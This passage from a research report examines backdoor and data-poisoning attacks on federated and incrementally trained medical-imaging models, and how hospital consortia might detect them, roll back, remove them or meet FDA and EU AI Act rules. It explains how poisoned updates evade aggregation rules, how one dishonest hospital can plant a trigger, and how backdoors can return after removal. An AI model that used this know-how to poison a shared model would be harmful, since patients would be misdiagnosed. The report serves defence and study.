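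The repair used 2,000 images, fewer than the average participant held. A consortium could get such images from one trusted hospital, but the theory assumes that they represent the patients of every hospital. If they came from a single scanner, repeated repairs might make the model worse for the other hospitals. Some updates could also be small enough to pass the filter but too large for the repair to undo, and the claim that a good combination of filter and repair leaves no such gap is a conjecture.

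*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) describes a server that detects backdoors by looking for unusually uniform internal responses in a model. Training a backdoor tends to produce this uniformity because the backdoor has to work reliably. The server uses 64 reference images for this check, and separately looks for oversized updates. In tests where the participants' data differed from one another, the attack success rate averaged about 1.67%. The check for uniformity might wrongly flag a hospital with very uniform scans, since images from one scanner can form a tight cluster.

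### Backdoor leakage

*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "backdoor leakage" for the way small failures of a defence accumulate. A defence may remove most of the poison in a round but rarely removes all of it, so if training continues long enough, the model still learns the backdoor.

The attack was tested on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 3% of the participants dishonest in each round. Its success rate eventually approached 100% against clipping, added noise, Multi-Krum, FLAME and several other defences.

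The paper gives the length of training as both 12,000 and 1,200 rounds. If a consortium trains for 100 rounds at each yearly update, 1,200 rounds would take 12 years and 12,000 would take 120. The number of rounds in which the attacker takes part matters more than the number of years, and one dishonest hospital among 20 is 5% of the participants, so leakage could be faster in a consortium than in this test.

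The experiment also differs from the incremental learning hospitals would want, because Wang, Hayase and colleagues aimed for good performance on current data and did not require the model to retain older skills. They therefore did not test whether a remedy for forgetting would speed up the leak by preserving what got through in earlier rounds.

### A second model that stops early

The shadow learning defence assumes that a model trained for years will acquire a backdoor, so it adds a second model to check the first. In the basic version, whoever runs the server knows which answer the attacker wants, for example "clear".

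1. The main model trains on everyone's updates with no defence. It becomes accurate, and it also learns the backdoor.
2. Once the main model's accuracy on "clear" images levels off, the server starts a second model from scratch. It filters out suspicious participants and stops training as soon as the second model does well on "clear" images.
3. The main model reads each new scan first. If it gives any answer other than "clear", that answer stands. If it says "clear", the second model decides.
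4. When the "clear" images change noticeably, the server discards the second model and trains a new one.

Stopping training early works when attackers are few, because the model learns the ordinary task before the backdoor. With 3% dishonest participants, accuracy on the characters reached 99% while the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. With 25%, the model learned the backdoor first. The filter is meant to reduce the dishonest share enough for early stopping to help.

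With 3% dishonest participants, the attack success rate was 0.13% on EMNIST and 0.92% on CIFAR-10. The table compares the method with the best of the other defences at higher shares of dishonest participants.

| Dishonest share | EMNIST: best other defence | EMNIST: two models | CIFAR-10: best other defence | CIFAR-10: two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| 25% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 87.3% | 3.6% |
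| 35% | 99.0% | 3.1% | 89.0% | 9.7% |
| 45% | 98.8% | 5.0% | 88.9% | 18.7% |

The method also worked when some characters became much rarer partway through. With 15% dishonest participants, the attack success rate was 1.0% and clean accuracy was 99.7%.

Small groups of hospitals would get less from the filter. The proof that it works requires the number of participants in a round to grow with *d*²/*α*³, where *d* is the length of the numerical summary each participant sends and *α* is the dishonest share. At *α* = 5%, 1/*α*³ alone is 8,000, so the proof doesn't cover a consortium of 20, though the filter may still work there.

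Differences between participants also weaken the defence. When the researchers divided EMNIST by writer, the attack success rate with 15% dishonest participants rose to 3.1%. Each participant in that test sent a summary of its images of the target category. When participants sent only a summary of all their images, which reveals less about them, the rate was 57%. The basic threat model is also limited to dishonest participants who poison their data but calculate their updates correctly, so it excludes a hospital that edits the weights directly.

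In a screening programme, where most scans are clear, the second model would decide most cases. This is worrying because that model has trained only briefly and may never have learned from an unusual hospital. A server that does not know the target answer can train a second model for each likely target, but this takes more computation.

*FLIP* (2022), another defence paper, supports the general point about persistence. When attackers made up 40% of participants in every round, Multi-Krum reduced the attack success rate only from 85% to 62%. A search up to early December 2026 found no later direct test of leakage over thousands of poisoned rounds, and more recent work mostly covers shorter attacks.

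### What newer tests found

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *BackFed*, a common benchmark of 14 attacks and 17 defences, because earlier papers' settings differed too much for anyone to compare their results. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker controlled ten of 100 participants, and ten participants trained in each round. The repeated attacks lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without attacks.

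The table shows the success rates of three attacks. The first is a single round of greatly enlarged updates with a fixed pattern as the trigger. The second uses the same kind of trigger in repeated updates of ordinary size. The third, called IBA, also repeats its updates but optimises the trigger to fool the model.

| Rule | Enlarged updates, once | Repeated updates | Repeated, optimised trigger |
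|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |

The trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates almost completely, but it did worse than plain averaging against the repeated ones. Krum had the opposite problem, because the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum selected them as the consensus. A consortium that tested its defence against only one of these attacks could choose a rule that fails against the other.

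Although the median barely weakened the backdoor during the repeated attack, it made the backdoor fade sooner afterwards. Once the attack stopped, the backdoor kept working on more than half of the triggered images for 263 rounds under plain averaging, but for only 6 under the median. The faster fading helps only if the dishonest hospital leaves or stops attacking.

The column of 100% results overstates how badly aggregation fails. Dao and colleagues found that the optimised trigger could already fool the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. That part of the attack is adversarial noise, which no aggregation method would remove.

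Detectors did little better. In the repeated fixed-pattern attack, Multi-Krum found 83% of the malicious updates, and 83% of the updates it rejected were malicious, but the researchers had supplied the expected number of attackers. FLAME, which ran without that number, found 11.5% of the malicious updates, and about 96% of the updates it rejected were not malicious.

One malicious participant can also be enough to plant a backdoor. In *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker controlled one participant in 100, which trained in about five of the 50 attack rounds. On CIFAR-10 with very uneven data, the attack success rate was above 70% against ten of 12 defences. Only Krum and FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server calculates from its own trusted data, kept it below 50%. With some defences, the backdoor still worked almost every time after 2,000 rounds. This attack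 optimises its trigger too, so adversarial noise may account for some of its success.

A hospital in a small consortium would probably train in all 50 rounds. *SoK*, a November 2026 review by Lian, Zeng and Wang (not the review of medical language models with the same short title), shows why this matters. It examines attacks in which several participants each plant one piece of a trigger. Most of the strength of these attacks came from having more attackers, though researchers had credited it to splitting the trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average.

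In one setting, a single attacker that sent four enlarged updates came within 6.1 points of the result achieved by four attackers that sent one each. A malicious hospital that stays in a consortium for years may therefore not need accomplices.

The review also tested defences on CIFAR-10 with four dishonest participants in 100. Multi-Krum reduced the attack success rate to 9%, FLTrust to 21% and FLAME to 28%, while clipping with noise left it at 71%. In *BackFed*, which used more attackers and differed in other settings, the rate with FLAME was 84%. Good results in one of these simulations don't reliably predict results in another, let alone in real hospitals. Of the 19 attack studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed, 12 did not measure whether the backdoor survived after the attackers stopped.

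### A guarantee from voting

*CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) divides the participants into groups, and each group trains its own model by federated learning. All the models then vote on each image. The method does not try to recognise malicious updates.

Suppose there are 20 groups, and for a certain X-ray 14 models correctly vote for pneumonia, five for "clear" and one for something else. The correct answer leads by 9. One dishonest hospital belongs to one group, so at worst it controls one vote. It can turn a vote for pneumonia into a vote for "clear", which reduces the lead by 2. Four dishonest hospitals in four different groups could make the result 10 to 9, and pneumonia would still win. With five, it would lose. In general, the answer is safe from *m* dishonest hospitals if

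lead ≥ 2*m*

where the lead counts as one vote smaller if a tie would go against the correct answer.

The certified accuracy for *m* attackers is the share of test images on which the correct answer has a lead this large. Accuracy cannot fall below this share, whatever the corrupted models predict. The researchers simulated 100 participants, each with images of only two of the ten digits in MNIST. They formed 20 groups, each as varied as possible, so that every group's model would be trained on all ten digits. With 50 training images per participant, certified accuracy was 90.2% with no attackers. It stayed above 80% with up to five attackers and above 60% with up to nine. When the researchers formed the groups at random, it stayed above 80% with up to two attackers and above 60% with up to three.

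A single shared model had a certified accuracy of nearly 0% with one attacker. This sounds alarming, but it follows from the definition, because a single model has only one vote and can never lead by 2. It does not show that every attack would succeed. (In a separate test with real attacks, one to three attackers were enough to bring the success rate against a single model close to 100%.)

The guarantee's main attraction for a model that keeps learning is that it does not weaken with more rounds. The calculation already assumes that a dishonest hospital controls its group's model completely, so leakage cannot weaken the guarantee. This holds only while the groups remain separate. If a hospital changes groups, or if all the groups start a new stage from one combined model, a single attacker could influence several votes. The limit *m* must also cover every hospital that has ever been dishonest,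 unless its group has since retrained from a clean start. These conditions follow from how the vote works, and the experiments did not include successive stages.

The guarantee also depends on an honest server. It applies to ordinary test images, so it does not cover a trigger that also fools the untouched models. It does not fully cover how the groups form either. Nakada and colleagues sort participants by their first updates, and they acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate its update to influence which group it joins. They calculated certified accuracy from groups that formed with no attacker present. If every group started from the same pretrained weights, a backdoor planted by the weights' supplier could affect every vote.

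Forming more groups gives more votes, but each model learns from fewer patients, and every scan has to pass through all the models. For 100 participants with simple images, 20 groups of five gave the best balance. Twenty hospitals might form five groups of four. With two possible diagnoses, at least four of the five models would have to be right for the answer to be safe from one dishonest hospital, and all five for it to be safe from two.

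For five hospitals to have five votes, each would have to train its own model alone. In the brain-scan study by Sheller and colleagues, models trained this way did much worse than the federated one. Voting might recover some of that loss, but a consortium this small would still lose much of the benefit of collaborating. Nobody has shown how useful the guarantee would be for medical images, since the tests used only MNIST and similarly small pictures of clothing.

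### Filtering updates that nobody can see

Most of these defences need to examine individual updates, which secure aggregation hides to protect patients' privacy. In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If one hospital's update is 0.9 and the other's is 10, the first might send 0.9 + 57 = 57.9 and the second 10 − 57 = −47. The server can add these to get the correct total, 10.9, but can't work out either hospital's update.

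In the example with five hospitals, the server would see only the total of 14.2. It could calculate the mean but not the median, and it could not tell whether one hospital had sent 10 or all five had sent 2.84. *FORTA* (2025) describes this conflict as a fundamental challenge, since detecting malicious updates requires access to the individual updates that privacy protection hides.

Hospitals can keep their updates private and still have them checked by dividing each update between two servers. For example, a hospital splits 10 into 83 and −73 and sends one number to each server. Neither number reveals the update on its own, but the servers can jointly check whether the update is too large. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a scheme of this kind, Elsa, which keeps honest hospitals' updates private even if one server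 is dishonest. If the servers shared their numbers, they could reconstruct every update, so the hospitals would need two operators they trust not to collude.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) takes another approach, calculating with encrypted numbers to apply more complex robust rules and let hospitals verify that the server combined the updates correctly. It notes that existing private systems often enforce only simple rules such as clipping. Clipping is therefore the easiest check to combine with privacy, but it barely reduced the success of the repeated attack in *BackFed*.

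The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, has a similar problem. A server can find it through a series of weighted averages, and *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a version that does not reveal any hospital's contribution. But the repeated attack in *BackFed* succeeded on 81% of triggered images against a rule based on the geometric median, compared with 58% against plain averaging.

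Some designs reveal just enough about the updates to allow better filtering. *FORTA* and similar methods let the server judge updates by how far apart they are, which is the information Krum needs, without seeing their contents. Trusted hardware is more flexible because a sealed part of the server's processor can run any filter and release only the result, but the hospitals then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The most speculative proposal is *CQSA* (2026), which divides participants into clusters and uses quantum communication to hide the updates within each one.

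These are mostly research designs, many published since 2025. A private version of a filter will usually miss whatever the ordinary version misses. Voting could avoid much of the conflict, because if the hospitals formed groups at random, the server would not need to compare their updates, and each group could use secure aggregation internally. *CARVY-FL*'s more effective grouping would need changes to allow this, because it starts by examining an update from every participant. Small groups also provide less privacy. In a group of two, each hospital can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's.

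## What safeguards does a hospital consortium need around each update?

No filter or voting rule catches every poisoned update, so a consortium also needs safeguards before training starts and after a new model reaches patients. In a hypothetical consortium, ten hospitals share a model that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "clear". Each month, one hospital trains the model on 2,000 of its own X-rays, then all ten start using the new version and the next hospital trains it further. When Hospital 4's turn comes, a technician there has added a faint pattern to 100 of its "clear" X-rays without changing their labels, hoping the model will learn to associate the pattern with the "clear" label.

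Four parties share the work of keeping the model safe. A data steward at each hospital is responsible for that hospital's images and labels. A coordinating office supplies the software and stores every version of the model. A test team from hospitals other than the one that just trained the model examines each new version. A clinical safety lead can withdraw the model at any time. Nobody should hold two of these jobs for the same update.

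| Safeguard | Who is responsible | What it stops | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of members | Coordinating office | Impostors, badly secured hospitals | A trusted hospital's dishonest employee | General security practice |
| Signed records of images and labels | Data steward | Changes to files after the scan | A compromised scanner | Expert advice |
| Control of code and pretrained weights | Coordinating office | Altered training software | A fault the supplier put there | Expert advice; experiments show the threat |
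| Limits on one hospital's influence | Coordinating office | Large doses of poison | Small doses | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Quarantine and outside tests | Test team | Sabotage, clumsy backdoors | A backdoor with an unknown trigger | Experiments on sabotage only |
| Approval by two parties | Test team and safety lead | One corrupt official | A fault neither can see | General security practice |
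| Monitoring by site | Each hospital | Faults that affect many patients | A rarely used trigger | Expert advice |
| Comparison with older models | Safety lead | A recent backdoor in active use | A backdoor the older models share | Expert advice |
| Review by clinicians | Radiologists | Obvious errors | Plausible errors | Expert advice |
| Saved versions and rollback | Coordinating office | A fault with a known starting point | A fault of unknown age | Proposed by researchers; cost untested |

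### Before Hospital 4 trains

The coordinating office vets each hospital when it joins. It checks which staff and contractors can change training files and whether the hospital logs those changes. These checks would not expose the technician, whose job and access are legitimate, but the log might later help investigators.

The office should also ask what data each member will supply. In the prompt attack by Nguyen, Tran and Ho, the attacker was the only source of data for one category. Requiring at least two hospitals to supply scans for every category, including healthy scans, would remove that advantage. It is unclear how much safer this would make the model.

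Signed records are the best defence against this technician. When the scanner produces an X-ray, software calculates the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs it with a digital key that the technician cannot use. The radiologist signs the label in the same way. Before training, the software recalculates the hashes, and those of the 100 altered images don't match the signed ones.

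Hospitals also change files for good reasons, which makes checking hashes harder in practice. They remove patients' names, shrink images and adjust contrast, and each step changes the hash. The record therefore has to list every step, so that the steward can repeat them on the scanner's original file and confirm that they produce the same training image. Abtahi recommends tracking the origin of organ-allocation records and suppliers' models, and notes that hospitals' image archives often lack such tracking.

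A signature shows who vouched for a file, but the file may still be false. A compromised scanner, like the one Yang and colleagues simulated, would sign an image that already contained the trigger, and a hospital with dishonest managers could sign any file.

Some researchers propose keeping these records on a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can secretly rewrite. *Secure healthcare data management using federated learning, blockchain, and explainable artificial intelligence* (Bhardwaj and Sumangali, 2026) reviews 26 studies and describes a design in which a blockchain checks and records each hospital's model update. It also lists slow processing among blockchain's problems. Ten hospitals that know each other could probably get similar protection by exchanging copies of an ordinary signed log. Neither kind of log corrects an entry that was false when it was recorded.

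The coordinating office also signs the training code, and each hospital runs only that version. This would block the blind attack by Guo and colleagues, which relies on altered training software. The same check confirms that the pretrained weights are the ones the supplier published, but it cannot detect whether someone at the supplier had already poisoned them.

Finally, the office can cap how many images a hospital uses, how many passes it makes over them and how far the weights may move. In sequential training, outsiders can verify only the cap on weight movement, because they see the weights but not the training. Caps also do little against attacks that need few images. Nguyen, Tran and Ho needed only five for a success rate above 90%.

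The order in which hospitals train the model also matters. Pawlak and colleagues found that sabotage did the most damage in the first stage, because the model then struggled to learn useful patterns later. A dishonest hospital that trains last has a different advantage, since no honest hospital trains after it. The consortium should therefore put the hospitals it has checked most carefully first and last.

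### Testing version 4

When Hospital 4 finishes training, it sends the model to the coordinating office instead of to Hospital 5. The office quarantines this version 4 so that nobody can train it further or use it on patients. The test team then runs versions 3 and 4 on the same X-rays.

Those X-rays must come from other hospitals, and Hospital 4 must never have seen them, because images held back from a poisoned batch may be poisoned too. Testing on clean images can reveal sabotage. When Pawlak and colleagues blurred the images in half of the categories in one stage of CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images from that stage was 45.8% immediately afterwards, compared with 67.2% without the attack.

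Pawlak and colleagues add that a defender cannot know in advance how accurate a model should be on categories it has never learned. The ten hospitals have an easier task, because every stage trains the model on the same two categories and they can use version 3's accuracy as the standard.

The test needs many images. If the model is 93% accurate and the team tests it on 500 X-rays from one hospital, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 10,000 X-rays, five times as many as a hospital supplies for training. Comparing the two versions image by image helps, because the team can then look at the X-rays on which the versions disagree.

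Even a very large test on ordinary X-rays can miss a backdoor. Abtahi recommends adversarial testing before a supplier's model goes into use, and the same idea applies to each update. The team adds patches and patterns to X-rays and checks whether they change version 4's answers more than version 3's. This finds only triggers similar to the ones the team tries.

Automated tools search more widely, but Nguyen, Tran and Ho's backdoor evaded two of the best known. Neural Cleanse did not flag the model after the first, fifth or tenth stage. STRIP blends each image it checks with several clean ones. If the model keeps giving the same answer, a trigger is probably overriding everything else. With this attack, the answers for triggered images varied about as much as those for ordinary ones.

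The team should test Hospital 4's contribution separately as well as the combined model, because Clarke and colleagues found in experiments that either test alone can miss a problem. In federated learning, the server can apply only one hospital's update to the shared model, test the result, and then test the model with all the updates. Secure aggregation makes the first test impossible. In sequential training, Hospital 4 would have to train a trial model on its own X-rays while someone from the test team watched.

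A member of the test team and the safety lead must both sign each update before release, and neither may work at Hospital 4. They sign the hash of the exact file they tested, and the hospitals' software loads only that file. A corrupt engineer at the coordinating office therefore cannot swap in a different model after the tests.

The technician's backdoor could still pass all these tests, since it doesn't change the model's diagnoses on ordinary X-rays and nobody on the team knows the pattern that triggers it. If the signed image records did not expose the backdoor, the model goes into use with it.

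### Once the model is in use

Abtahi's proposals include releasing a model in steps. Version 4 could start at two hospitals and read every X-ray for a week or two without showing clinicians its answers. This trial would reveal a model that fails on a scanner missing from the test images, but it would reveal the backdoor only if someone used the trigger during the trial.

Each hospital then compares the model's answers with radiologists' final diagnoses, separately for each scanner and diagnosis. If the backdoor affected hundreds of patients at one hospital, the change would be hard to overlook. But twenty wrong answers among 10,000 X-rays would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

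Comparing the model with others could reveal smaller effects. Abtahi proposes a system called MEDLEY, which would run the current version alongside the two before it and models from other suppliers. Clinicians would look for patterns in the disagreements, such as a sudden increase for one group of patients. If models with different designs agree with each other but not with the older versions, patients or medical practice have probably changed. If one model disagrees with all the rest, it is the most likely source of the problem.

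When version 7 is in use, the two versions before it, 5 and 6, may also contain Hospital 4's backdoor. All three could then classify a triggered X-ray as clear, and nobody would see a disagreement. The consortium should therefore also keep running a much older, thoroughly tested version, although it will raise more false alarms as it becomes outdated. Models from other suppliers help only if they were trained on different data.

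Abtahi notes that even expert radiologists disagree on about 3–5% of cases. If the models disagreed at that rate on 100,000 X-rays a year, clinicians would have 8 to 14 cases a day to review across the ten hospitals. They could probably manage that workload, but would find it difficult to notice an attack that added only one or two cases a week. Abtahi describes the scheme as unvalidated, and its costs and false-alarm rate are unknown.

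Clinicians' routine reading of X-rays is the last check, and some designs make errors easier for them to spot. Abtahi gives the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that converts a video of a smile into 13 landmarks on the face and teeth and eight measurements. An anatomically impossible result would stand out, but an attacker could keep false results within the normal range so that they don't.

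### What rollback costs

Suppose that, a month after version 7 enters use, a radiologist notices the same faint pattern on several missed cases, and investigators trace it to Hospital 4. The safety lead withdraws version 7 that day. Radiologists can work without a model for a while, or the hospitals can return to version 3. Version 3 was not trained on X-rays from Hospitals 4 to 7, so the test team should check how well it reads them before the hospitals use it again.

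Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each stage and testing it immediately afterwards. If the test fails, the group restores the saved version and skips the stage. Because the problem is caught so quickly, the group loses only one contribution. Here, Hospitals 5, 6 and 7 have already trained on top of the bad stage, so restoring version 3 would also discard their work.

If stage *k* is bad and the group discovers this after stage *n*, it loses the bad stage and the *n* − *k* honest stages that followed, which is three honest stages in this case. If the group discovered the problem only after all ten hospitals had trained, and the bad stage was equally likely to be any of the ten, it would lose 4.5 honest stages on average.

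Hospitals 5 to 7 can repeat their training from version 3 if they still have the scans and permission to use them. At one stage a month, this takes three months. If a hospital has deleted its scans, its contribution is permanently lost. Consortia that chose incremental learning because they could not keep their data therefore lose the most in a rollback.

Subtracting Hospital 4's change from the weights of version 7 is unsafe because the later hospitals calculated their changes on a model that already contained the backdoor. Federated learning has the same problem, so the server has to return to the version before the first poisoned update and repeat every round since then.

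Besides the weights, the coordinating office needs to save the old importance estimates, prompts or replayed images, depending on how the group prevents forgetting. If any of the technician's 100 X-rays remain among the replayed images, repeating the later stages with them could bring back the backdoor.

Rollback might be much easier with a design that adds a separate module at each stage, like the one by Lin and colleagues. The group could delete Hospital 4's module, along with the stored reference points that direct images to it, and keep the later modules. However, this software also uses the earlier modules when it corrects suspicious labels at a later stage, so a poisoned module might have influenced those that followed. Lin and colleagues did not test deletion.

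### Finding the patients

All ten hospitals used versions 4 to 7 to read X-rays, so the affected patients could be at any of them. To find these patients, each hospital needs a log that records the patient, the image, the model version, the model's output and the clinician's decision. The hospital should also keep the image exactly as the model received it, because an intruder may have altered only that copy.

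Suppose these versions classified 33,000 X-rays in four months. One hundred came from patients with pneumonia and carried the pattern, and the versions labeled 95 of them clear. Investigators can search for the pattern if they know it. Otherwise, they can run version 3 on all 33,000 X-rays and select those that it labels pneumonia but the later versions labeled clear. If version 3 detects 93% of pneumonia cases, it will find about 88 of the 95. If 1.5% of the other X-rays also meet these criteria, radiologists will have about 580 images to reread.

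This works only if version 3 is clean and the pattern does not cause it to make errors too. The benefit to patients depends on the disease. Four months later, most pneumonia cases will have cleared up or become serious, so the search would mainly let the hospitals inform patients and measure the harm. With a slow-growing cancer, a second reading might still change the treatment.

### Can more training remove a backdoor?

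If the group cannot tell when a backdoor entered, or cannot repeat the honest stages, it may try to remove the backdoor from the current model. Nguyen, Tran and Ho tested two removal methods on a model that had learned in ten stages. Ordinary retraining on 1,200 clean images, 5% of the data, had almost no effect on the backdoor. Feature shift tuning, which resets the model's final layer and pushes the new weights away from the old ones, removed the backdoor completely, but the model forgot much of what it had learned. It forgot the most with only 600 stored images.

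Feature shift tuning also requires stored images from every stage, which prompt-based models are meant to make unnecessary. Nguyen, Tran and Ho point out that the method does not check whether there is a backdoor, so a consortium could lose that much accuracy even when there is none. They suggest deleting the prompts that clean images rarely use, but did not test this.

A newer method performs much better on ordinary models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) treat the backdoor as a previously learned skill and try to make the model forget it. The table compares their results with those for incremental learners.

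| Removal method | Did the model learn in stages? | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining (Nguyen, Tran and Ho) | Yes | 99.6% → 97–99% | Largely preserved |
| Feature shift tuning (Nguyen, Tran and Ho) | Yes | 99.6% → 0% | 62% → 41–57% |
| I-BAU (Guo and colleagues) | Yes | 90% → 88% | 83% → 79% |
| Ordinary retraining (Lin and colleagues) | Yes | 1–41% afterwards | 74–80% afterwards |
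| Deliberate forgetting (Zhu and colleagues) | No | 99.6% → 1–5% | 90% → 86% |

Zhu and colleagues' method repeats two steps. It first alters clean images so that they set off the backdoor but still show the same object, then trains the model to label these images correctly. To target the backdoor with as little effect as possible on ordinary images, a penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation discourages changes to the weights that matter for ordinary images, and a second term rewards changes to the weights that matter for the backdoor.

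The method was tested on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, using clean images equal to 5% of the training data. The eight older methods in the same comparison left average attack success rates of 10% to 55%. Clean-label attacks were the hardest to undo because the backdoor and normal classification rely on many of the same features. Removing one of these, Narcissus, lowered accuracy from 91% to between 82% and 84%. Removing the latent attack by Guo and colleagues might also lower accuracy for the same reason.

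Zhu and colleagues also show that a backdoor can return after it seems to have been removed. They took models that three leading methods had apparently cleaned, then trained them briefly on data with a few poisoned examples. The attack success rate rose above 80% in most cases, while models that had never had a backdoor resisted the same training. The rate stayed low in models cleaned with their own method. In a chain of hospitals, a dishonest member can try to restore the backdoor this way at its next turn, so the consortium should suspend that member before trying to repair the model.

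Lin and colleagues' figures are the most recent for incremental learners, but they are hard to trust. Each comes from a single run, and with ordinary retraining, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was higher with poisoned data (74% to 77%) than with clean data (39%), which makes little sense. Their own method, which filters the data before training, did much better. This supports prevention over repair, at least for the attacks they tried, all of which changed the labels, unlike the technician's attack.

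The wider research on backdoor defences has similar weaknesses. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers in a third review, *SoK*. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and few papers covered clean-label attacks or attackers who knew about the defence. Nearly 60% of the defences work only after training, when the attacker has already succeeded. The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the data, the model and the attack.

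On this evidence, returning to a clean version of the model is safer than trying to repair a poisoned one, provided the hospitals know which version is clean. Repair is worth trying when no version is known to be clean, but the hospitals should then treat the repaired model as new and test it from the beginning.

### The case for a locked model

The ten hospitals could avoid many of these difficulties by locking the model instead of training it in stages, then training a new one from scratch each year on data they have vetted. Pawlak and colleagues point out that poisoned data has no effect on a model with fixed weights. An attacker would have one chance a year to influence the model instead of one a month, and the test team could put a year's effort into a single release.

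Retraining from scratch also dilutes the technician's 100 X-rays, from 5% of one stage to 0.5% of the ten hospitals' combined 20,000. If investigators later discover the tampering, the group can retrain without Hospital 4's data and keep every other hospital's contribution. The retraining must start from weights that predate the tampering. If the group continues from last year's model, it is still doing incremental learning, just once a year, and an old backdoor can survive.

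The hospitals need not give up accuracy for this. In the brain-scan study by Sheller and colleagues, both pooled and federated training did better than sending the model once through a chain of hospitals. Federated retraining would also keep the scans at each hospital, but the coordinating office could not inspect them and would have to rely on the hospitals' signed records.

A locked model can still contain a backdoor. Nguyen, Tran and Ho's 25 images were 0.1% of their data, so dilution alone may not be enough protection. A backdoor that gets through the annual review stays in use for up to a year, and one in a supplier's weights returns every time the group starts from them. The model can also become outdated, which matters most when a hospital replaces its scanner or a new disease appears. The safety lead could then switch the model off at the affected hospitals, or the group could retrain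 early with the same checks.

The main obstacle to retraining from scratch is that every hospital must keep its old scans and permission to use them. If the hospitals can do this, they have little reason to accept the extra risk of incremental learning. If they must delete scans after a few months, a model trained from scratch would learn only from recent patients, and incremental learning may be the only way to benefit from the earlier ones. Such a group could still limit its exposure by training incrementally throughout the year but releasing only one fully tested version for use with patients.

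## Do current rules require these safeguards?

Current rules require only some of these safeguards, and few of them by name. In the United States, no binding rule on medical devices mentions data poisoning. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to address it, but that duty will not cover medical devices until 2 August 2028, and a pending reform could change how it applies. Until then, manufacturers and hospitals mainly have general duties to keep devices safe and patient records secure.

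Most of these duties begin when clinicians use a model on patients. The AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the FDA has separate rules for experimental devices. A backdoor planted during a research project can remain in the weights when the model becomes a product.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

US law generally treats software that analyses medical images as a medical device. The manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA can approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, a power Congress wrote into law in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and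 introduce them, and assess their impact. Plans are optional and the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan generally has to apply again.

Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the plans as covering changes that result from a device's continued learning. But companies must specify and validate the changes up front and then carry them out "exactly as planned", according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). A plan therefore suits a model that learns in stages, with a test after each one, much better than a model that changes with every patient. Software may install the updates automatically if the plan provides for it.

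The ten hospitals from the earlier example could probably write such a plan. It might allow monthly training on chest X-rays from named hospitals, require each new version to reach a set accuracy on a fixed test set, and keep the old version in use if the new one fails. Adding a new diagnosis would fall outside the plan, and adding a hospital with an unfamiliar type of scanner might too. The consortium would also need one legal entity to act as the manufacturer and take responsibility for training at all ten sites.

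If the plan requires only accuracy tests, a version with a backdoor can reach patients without a new FDA review, though an ordinary review might not find the backdoor either. The consortium can also write signed image records, outside testing and rollback into its plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the consortium has to meet those conditions for each update.

### What the FDA expects on poisoning

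The FDA's most direct treatment of the subject is a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. According to the National Law Review's summary, the draft lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and defines it as the deliberate injection of fake or maliciously modified data. Its pages are labelled "Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the document was still a draft in May 2026, though the FDA may have finalised it since.

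The binding law, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is more general. It covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their manufacturers must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, keep the device reasonably secure, and give the FDA a list of its software components. That list would help trace a compromised software library, but the section does not mention training data, so the list would not reveal 100 altered X-rays.

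In practice, a manufacturer may have to address data poisoning anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including some on data poisoning. Some questions concerned products with no internet connection. The FDA has also recognised AAMI CR515:2025, an industry report on the security of medical devices that use machine learning. A company that cannot answer the reviewers' questions risks delay or refusal, so even a draft can affect what manufacturers do. The evidence for this is one law firm's experience with its clients, and the firm published no figures.

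### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent assessor (a notified body) to examine it. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under this rule.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. (The Act calls attacks on pretrained components "model poisoning", which is narrower than NIST's use of the term.)

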